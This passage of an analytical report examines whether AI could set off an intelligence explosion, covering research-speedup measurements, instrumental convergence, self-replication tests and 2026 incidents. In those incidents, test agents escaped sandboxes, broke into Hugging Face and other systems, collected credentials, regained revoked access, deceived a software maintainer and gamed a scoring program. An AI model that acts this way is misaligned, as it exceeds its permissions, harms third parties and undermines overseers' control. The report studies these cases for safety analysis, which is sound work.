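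Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. The first is the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The second is a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the results to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. These two changes made up 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

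Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from buying more chips. A company that had switched to transformers in 2017 and balanced its models well, but never bought more chips, would have seen little of that progress. If so, crediting all of it to researchers makes estimates of r too high for a software-only explosion, which is one reason Eth and Davidson lowered their range. The finding also bears on the compound claim, because a program with only a few chips would gain much less from better algorithms than a large company does.

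But an intelligence explosion inside a leading company would start with a large stock of chips. If AI researchers there discovered something as important as the transformer, the company could get its full large-scale benefit at once. The study shows that past gains needed scale, but it doesn't show how many such discoveries remain at the scale companies have already reached. Its own experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models, so its figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation.

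### Better algorithms or better data

Gundlach and colleagues judged models by how well they predicted a fixed kind of text, a measure that captures little of the gain from choosing better training text. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has mattered much more in recent years than most changes to the algorithms. He makes an exception for training on problems with checkable answers, but notes that this too depends on good sets of problems.

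*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on the website of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, tested a similar claim for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. The experimenters combined model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and gave the resulting small models ten fairly easy tests. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, well short of the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined several design changes. Both results are a reason for caution about Eth and Davidson's assumption that different kinds of software improvement multiply.

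If progress comes mainly from data, data could also become the main limit. Most of the text collections in the experiment were selected from the same store of web pages, and choosing among those pages more carefully can only help so much. An AI cannot increase the supply of web pages by reasoning better, although it can write new training text itself. The experiment did not test how well such synthetic data works.

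There are several replies. The experimenters suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think the main value of newer designs was to make very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't detect. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that AI could automate the search for better data, since this mostly consists of training models on different selections and comparing the results. Ho and colleagues argued that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage of data should matter less. A shortage is still likely to hurt where a computer cannot check answers, because an AI cannot then easily tell which of its own examples are worth learning from.

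### Whether cheaper AI means smarter AI

Estimates of r mostly measure how much less computing power a given ability requires over time, while an intelligence explosion is supposed to produce new abilities. Efficiency can help produce them, because a company that can train the same model with a tenth of the computing power can use the saving to train a larger one. When OpenAI improved on GPT-3.5, it released both a cheaper version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a more capable successor, GPT-4. A model that needs less computing power to run can also spend longer on each problem, which often improves the answer. Tadepalli still separates efficiency from capability, because a million copies of a weak researcher may not equal one strong researcher.

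In his October 2026 paper, he estimates a return for each. For efficiency, he combines four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed task has been falling, and gets a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew almost as fast, at about 2.4-fold a year. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore yields about 2.1 times as much AI labour from the same chips, barely more than the doubling an explosion requires. The efficiency return, which corresponds to r, is 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

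For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. He attributes a little under half of its growth to software and estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research hours that still need people. In his central estimate, the ceiling set by work that only people can do rises elevenfold with each doubling of research effort. Efficiency is therefore the more likely bottleneck, and it gave the lower return in 80 per cent of his simulations.

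The 60 per cent capability figure is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only 15 METR tasks that take people more than four hours. Including every task longer than an hour lowers it to about 30 per cent. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they test little of the judgement a researcher needs to choose a project.

Better measurement of efficiency would help most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The highest estimate among Tadepalli's sources is a 3.2-fold gain a year, which on its own would give a return of about 1.4. The lowest, about 9 per cent a year, counts only the part of the gain reported by Gundlach and colleagues that does not depend on scale, and would give a return of only 0.1.

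His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need and the possibility that AI will become better than any person at choosing research directions. These omissions bias its results in opposite directions. If experimental computing power counts as a research input alongside staff, total input has grown about 3.2-fold a year, and the central estimate of the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to 0.8.

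## How much AI speeds up AI research now

Even if research yields high returns, a feedback loop requires AI to do much of that research, and each better model must contribute enough to speed up work on the next. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In November 2026, METR, an outside group, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies or from data they agreed to share, and it covers well-defined tasks far better than the rest of research.

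### Code, agents and tasks

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it is based on lines of code, regardless of quality. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of its contribution, since compilers have long written almost all the instructions that processors carry out without doing most of the programming. People could not review the new code as quickly as Claude produced it, so review became a source of delay.

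In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

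Claude also did the measuring, using a method described in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026). One agent searched internal messages and documents for about 15,000 research activities, a second investigated how each had been done, and a third rated AI's contribution. If the third agent consistently overrated that contribution, the measured level would be too high, but the steep rise could still be real. A change in record-keeping would be harder to correct for. Agents leave written records of nearly everything they do, so a search of documents may find more AI-led activities simply because agents have become more common.

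OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures use, so an agent that runs for eight hours without achieving anything still counts as a full day. Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown too, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the agents.

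OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers had given them, excluding tasks with an uncertain outcome. The success rate generally rose between January and July. However, among the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed a human to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. "Intern" is OpenAI's own name for a system it defined and tested itself, and the system still needs a good deal of supervision.

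### With and without a score

AI does best at research when a computer can score the result. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as it can. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

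A METR experiment shows what can happen when less room for improvement is left. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose contributors compete to do the same. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements very cheaply, but their gains levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents seem to have found the easy improvements quickly and then gained little from extra time. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent. The agents' curve comes from a single run and the human labour cost from interviews, so the exact figures may be wrong.

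Agents have also succeeded at something closer to full research. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0 per cent, for doing no better than the weak supervisor, to 100 per cent, for matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

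Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement separately. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the earlier work and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 64 per cent. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The trend suggests that the models' judgement is improving, but a model that often improves on researchers' mistakes may still give poor advice when they are on the right track.

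### How much faster people think they work

The people who use these systems report large gains. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the self-reported gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. In March, the median answer among 130 research staff at Anthropic was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put the figure at around twelve on average, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

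All of these are guesses about how the respondents' work would have gone without AI. People can get even the direction of the effect wrong. An influential METR experiment found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slower. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. The October answers came from informal polls in the workplace chat program Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded them as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

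AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic did not save four years of salary, because it would never have assigned anyone to the job.

Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, overall progress could speed up by much less. Suppose the tasks that AI speeds up used to take 55 per cent of the time needed to develop a new model, and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole process would then be about twice as fast.

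### METR's estimate of the overall pace

To measure that overall pace directly, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other sources of error, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

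METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. It thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, compares METR's figure with Anthropic's recent estimates of the speedup, which were at least 1.5 times in the document for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could have argued for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate.

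Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. The index consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check.

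Readers can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR's access makes its report the best single source on the question, but readers have to take the figure of 80 per cent largely on trust.

Progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, and one good idea can speed it up as much as a great deal of automation. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, including the ECI, in data from 2023 onwards. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. They were already common by October 2025, so they are a less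 natural explanation for the later acceleration that METR measured.

People were still in charge throughout. METR found that most of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and had little confidence in this conclusion.

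### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace can be a single step up. For self-sustaining acceleration, the pace must keep rising even when chips and staff stop growing, and at Anthropic both were still growing. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of how close AI research is to that point. Three factors have to multiply to more than 1:

return to research × research gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

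They estimate r, the return to research, from growth rates, as Eth and Davidson did. The first factor is 1 because efficiency, research staff and the supply of chips for experiments have each roughly tripled every year.

The third factor comes from how ECI scores rise with training compute. If doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling compute, each doubling adds about 4.5 points. In the formula's logarithmic units, the factor is 6.5.

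Nobody has measured the second factor well, so Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large it would have to be. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to produce that gain.

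This is the threshold because a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by 4.5 points, which at 15 per cent per point roughly doubles research effort. With a return of 1, that eventually doubles efficiency again. At 9 per cent per point, research effort rises only about 1.5 times, so each gain in efficiency is smaller than the last.

They estimate that the actual figure is 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If staff were four times as productive after those 16 points, as the March poll suggests, productivity rose by an average of 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. The three factors then multiply to about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

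Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain this is and think fourfold is very likely too high. The fourfold figure also covers only the tasks that people do. Research needs experiments and chips as well, so total research effort should rise by less. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and they believe the gain per point has been growing. The later polls at Anthropic also suggest that it has. Going from six times as productive to twelve would clear the threshold if the newer model were less than about 4.5 points ahead, but two informal polls are weak evidence for that conclusion.

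The first factor is also very uncertain. The paper lists estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for all software improvements combined. If the fourfold uplift and the other inputs stay the same, these estimates give very different answers.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Product of the three factors |
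|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Under the highest estimate, the loop would already be strong enough, but that case assumes research effort has only been tripling each year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026, so effort may now be growing much faster, which would lower the return.

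### Naam's larger gap

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. By contrast, the product of 0.56 would need to rise by a factor of only 1.8 to reach 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use a growth model and base the uplift on what staff say. Naam puts more weight on what agents complete by themselves in real research. He calculates from OpenAI's figures that agents succeeded without help on only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80 per cent for tasks of about 15 minutes, and their results in July were little better than the average for the year so far. On METR's benchmark, Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent success rate on three-hour tasks. Naam extrapolates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have the same success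 rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times the length that OpenAI's agents managed in practice.

He admits that the two sets of tasks differ. Counting every task with a human intervention as a failure is also strict, since a researcher who corrects an agent for two minutes may still save an afternoon of work. So his comparison is better evidence against near-term full automation than against a large speed-up with people involved. It also ends in July, before Anthropic had finished training the newest models in METR's study.

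Different estimates of the uplift from AI could account for much of the disagreement. If we replace the fourfold figure in Cunningham and colleagues' formula with the 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey, the loop would need to be between 3.6 and 7.3 times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range. The survey covered technical workers in general, who may gain less from AI than staff at a leading laboratory do. Still, both conclusions are compatible with the same model, and a careful experiment on how much a better AI speeds up a research team would be more useful than another survey.

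### Narrow and broad capabilities

Naam expects AI to become superhuman in fields where machines can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, but not in general. Cunningham and colleagues' model similarly distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so AI could get better at improving AI at an accelerating rate while its ability to manage a project or run a business improved slowly, for example because there was too little good training data for such work.

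Even a narrow acceleration might be short-lived. AI is likely to help with some parts of training much more than others, and the parts it helps least will limit the overall gain. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can't make the whole run more than twice as efficient. Some programs also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which can look like the beginning of an explosion until the easy improvements run out.

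They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they think the first could lead to the second. While working to raise its benchmark scores, a narrow system might discover an algorithm that lets AI learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. Such an algorithm could quickly improve AI at work for which training data is scarce.

The doubled pace that METR reports may partly reflect narrow gains, because much of its index consists of tasks with clear answers. A company can use narrow gains immediately, because cheaper training is valuable whatever else its models can do. An AI that had to pay for its own chips would need broader skills, such as finding customers, keeping accounts and dealing with people who might try to cheat it.

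## Whether an AI could acquire resources on its own

AI companies buy the chips used to improve their models. The second part of the claim is that an AI could acquire such resources for itself. It would need a reason to seek them and the ability to get and keep them. Some writers argue that nearly any goal would give it a reason. Evidence about ability comes from tests and from real incidents in 2026, in which AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations but did not keep control of them.

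### Why almost any goal might be a reason

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that without very careful design, a robot whose only goal is to play chess would break into other machines and steal resources to play more and better chess. He said it would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not play chess while off.

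Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims, such as survival and the acquisition of resources, would help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For resources, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AI has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve the goal best.
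2. More energy, matter, money or computing power would help with almost any goal.
3. The AI is intelligent enough to recognise this and to find ways of getting them.
4. The benefit to its goal is greater than the cost, including the risk that people will stop it.
5. The AI will therefore try to get more resources, unless its goal itself rules this out.

A modest goal seems to be an exception to the second premise. Bostrom replied with the example of an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again, with a smaller benefit each time. But he added that this applies only if the AI has nothing better to do and loses nothing by using the resources. If each check has even a small drawback, the AI will soon stop.

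The fourth premise is the least secure for an AI that is just starting out. Bostrom thought a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to gather resources almost without limit, partly because self-copying space probes would make them very easy to acquire. But he said that agents without easy ways of getting resources may find it not worth the effort, and that competition with agents of similar power complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understood. An AI in today's world would face both difficulties, since people already own nearly everything it could use.

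In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine an agent with randomly selected desires. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more options open for later, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. One reply is that his models leave out the main use of resources, which is to put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. Money can buy many things, so an agent that keeps its options open will often want money. This reply is weaker if getting money requires a large risk, because Gallow's agent also tends to leave less to chance.

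Developers train AI models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so the models' goals are not chosen at random. Omohundro doubted that restrictions would hold, because an intelligent system would treat any barrier to its goal as another problem to solve. This objection applies only if training adds a restriction and leaves the original goal in place. If training changes the goal itself, the system has no barrier to overcome.

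An AI might also seek resources because its owner told it to make money. Its ability to get and keep them matters whether the motive is its own or its owner's.

### Degrees of autonomy

An agent that spends somebody else's money is very different from one that nobody can cut off, and there are several steps in between.

| Degree of autonomy | Example | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses what people provide | An agent orders supplies with its owner's bank card | The owner, at any time |
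| Earns more than it costs | An agent pays for its computing from sales, through accounts in its owner's name | The owner, the bank or the computing provider |
| Holds resources its owner can't reach | A copy of the agent rents servers and pays in cryptocurrency | The provider or the police, once they notice |
| Replaces what it loses | One provider closes the account, but other copies are already running elsewhere | Many providers and governments acting together |
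| Keeps computers and energy against opposition | An agent runs a data centre that the former operators can't switch off | Perhaps nobody, without using force |

The amount of money an agent handles is a poor measure of its autonomy. Trading programs have moved billions of dollars for years without holding any money of their own. The computer worm Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was still infecting machines more than a decade later, but a worm is small enough to hide on an ordinary office computer. A leading AI model needs expensive specialised chips, whose owners usually notice when somebody else is using them.

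The law is another obstacle, because an AI can't own property or sign a contract in its own name. To rent a building or hold an ordinary bank account, it needs a person or company to act for it, or it has to deceive someone.

### Earning, persuading, hiring and stealing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed economic productivity, social manipulation and hacking among the abilities that could give an AI power. An AI with money could also hire people.

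In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs tested whether an AI could earn money by running a business. In the experiment, called Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because Claude gave discounts to customers who asked for them and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools lost money much less often.

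Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. It also promised one simulated customer a refund and never paid it, which might have cost a real business more than it saved. Both tests measure earning with accounts and starting money that people supplied, so they provide little evidence about the later rows of the table.

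Persuasion may be a quicker source of money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, with Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, June 2026) reported that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence that an AI can persuade people to give money. To raise money for itself, it would also need people willing to listen, a cause they believed in and an account to receive the payments.

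An AI that can hire people can have them do nearly anything that software can't, such as signing a lease or replacing a broken machine. But its employees can report what they see to the police, and they can cheat the AI because it can't take them to court.

Theft can bring in the most money at once. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Those thieves had a state to shelter them, which an AI acting alone would not. Earning money is much slower, but satisfied customers don't try to get their money back.

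### Tests of self-replication

To survive a shutdown, an AI would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. AISI uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the skills this requires. The skills fall into four groups: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers set during training), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new computers, and staying there. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

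In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and to keep their access.

AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. If an agent succeeds at each of four steps 60 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all four 13 per cent of the time. But if twenty such agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 per cent. Repeated attempts help the agents only if a failure doesn't alert people who could stop the other attempts.

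AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world or that it would try to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. These results are also old for this field. The posts AISI had listed by late October 2026 include no newer self-replication result, so the scores published by then don't cover the models behind that year's break-ins.

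### Hugging Face and the other break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, with reduced safeguards, on systems meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got online anyway and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board during the main week.

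Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, had full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including login details. They also got into four accounts on four other services, though The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* notes that two of these gave them read-only access. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of wider effects on those services.

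The agents did not keep this access. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company began stopping the test runs that day. It later deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it. The agents depended on computers under OpenAI's control, so the company could stop them without finding every machine they had broken into.

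The agents' access to the internet through OpenAI's own systems had lasted longer, with one interruption, beginning on 26 May, almost eight weeks before the alarm. One team noticed some of the activity in late May, and staff who looked into an alert on 27 June decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July, after the agents had caused a breakdown, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and removed the login details the agents had obtained. By 8 July, agents were back online and had a new message board. They had replaced access they had lost, which is part of the fourth degree of autonomy in the table, but they got the opportunity because OpenAI restarted the tests and kept supplying the computing power.

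The incident is also some evidence about motives. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, login details and information that might be useful to the whole group. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour. Many agents kept working after they had the right answer because they expected the scoring program to reject it. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, they kept using resources to make sure they had reached a goal they had already reached. They were wrong about the scoring, and their efforts did not raise their scores.

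Part of this has a simpler explanation. During an earlier training run, agents had sometimes earned rewards after getting round restrictions, so training may have reinforced a habit of looking for extra access, even if the agents never worked out that access is useful for almost any goal. Two METR employees and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours and then worked for days on getting the scoring program to accept it. The agents seem to have been pursuing a test score, and there is little sign that they planned to become independent of OpenAI.

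Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* adds that these models, unlike OpenAI's, had not deliberately tried to escape, since a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them with internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that it would be carrying out a real attack, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model recognised that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

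AISI also had an incident, in a test where it had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Agents invented identities and tried to persuade the volunteer maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI reported no real-world harm. One agent left behind small resources, in the form of accounts and instructions, that later agents found and used.

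In a follow-up study, AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. It says Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents.

In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, people had given the agents a hacking task and were paying for their computing power. These cases are good evidence that agents can gain access to other people's systems, and that telling them a target is real may not stop them. They are much weaker evidence that an agent given an ordinary task would start collecting resources.

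### Compared with a frontier data centre

Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its models, was the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, with a power capacity of about 946 megawatts by Epoch AI's estimate. The table compares it with what agents are known to have reached or earned. The costs are rough and assume that building such a site costs $40 billion per gigawatt, that its electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that each of the 41 Hugging Face servers drew 10 kilowatts, as much as a server full of AI chips. Most of the 41 servers probably drew far less.

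| | Colossus 2 | Agents so far |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 946 megawatts | At most about 0.4 megawatts, at Hugging Face |
| Money | About $38 billion to build and $1.1 million a day for electricity | About $7,500 profit in a simulated year |
| Staff | Typically thousands of people to build such a site, and many more technicians and guards to run it | Nobody under an agent's lasting direction |
| Duration | Years | Days at Hugging Face, about eight weeks inside OpenAI |

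Even on the generous assumption about servers, the data centre uses about 2,300 times as much power as those the agents reached at Hugging Face. The simulated profit would pay for the data centre's electricity for nine and a half minutes. The $1.5 billion from the Bybit theft would cover about 4 per cent of the cost of building it.

An AI would need far less money to keep running than to train a better successor, which takes many thousands of chips. If a server with eight AI chips costs $20 an hour to rent, a year costs about $175,000. Several skilled freelance programmers together earn that much, and a capable agent might earn it alone. An agent that escaped with its own weights might therefore be able to pay for its server long before it could afford to upgrade itself in the way the compound claim requires.

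AI systems today get their largest amounts of computing power from companies that choose to provide it. If an AI's work is valuable enough, its owner has good reason to give it more chips without the AI having to steal anything, though the owner can take the chips back.

If an agent broke into Colossus 2 and gained full administrator rights, it would have access to the chips and could run its own programs on them until the operators noticed and cut the power. To possess the site, it would have to decide what the chips were used for and keep other users out, which would require staff who followed its orders or a company that owned the site on its behalf. Lasting control would be harder still, because someone would have to deliver electricity and replace broken chips and pumps while the former owner and the government tried to stop them. In the closest known case, agents spent eleven days in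 July 2026 back inside a system that OpenAI had just rebuilt, while OpenAI was still paying for their electricity.

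## Designing new technology without long experiments

An AI with enough chips and money would still have to design the new technology that the compound claim depends on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technical progress into years or months. Faster thinking would produce designs faster, but finding out whether each design works can take anywhere from seconds to decades.

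| What settles whether a design works | Examples | Usual time for a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Computation alone | Proofs, software, the logic of a chip | Seconds to days |
| A simulator, then a physical test | Aircraft wings, proteins that grip a chosen target | Hours or days to simulate, weeks to years to test |
| Physical or human trials | Drugs, materials that must last for decades | Years |

One product can fall into all three rows. A pacemaker has software that a computer can check, a circuit that engineers can simulate and an effect on the heart that researchers can measure only in patients.

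### Designs that a computer can check

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. An AI can therefore try thousands of proofs and discard the wrong ones without human help. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) notes that most of AI's recent discoveries came from fields where verification is fast. In mathematics, AI agents were solving several of Paul Erdős's problems every month, including some that had been open for decades.

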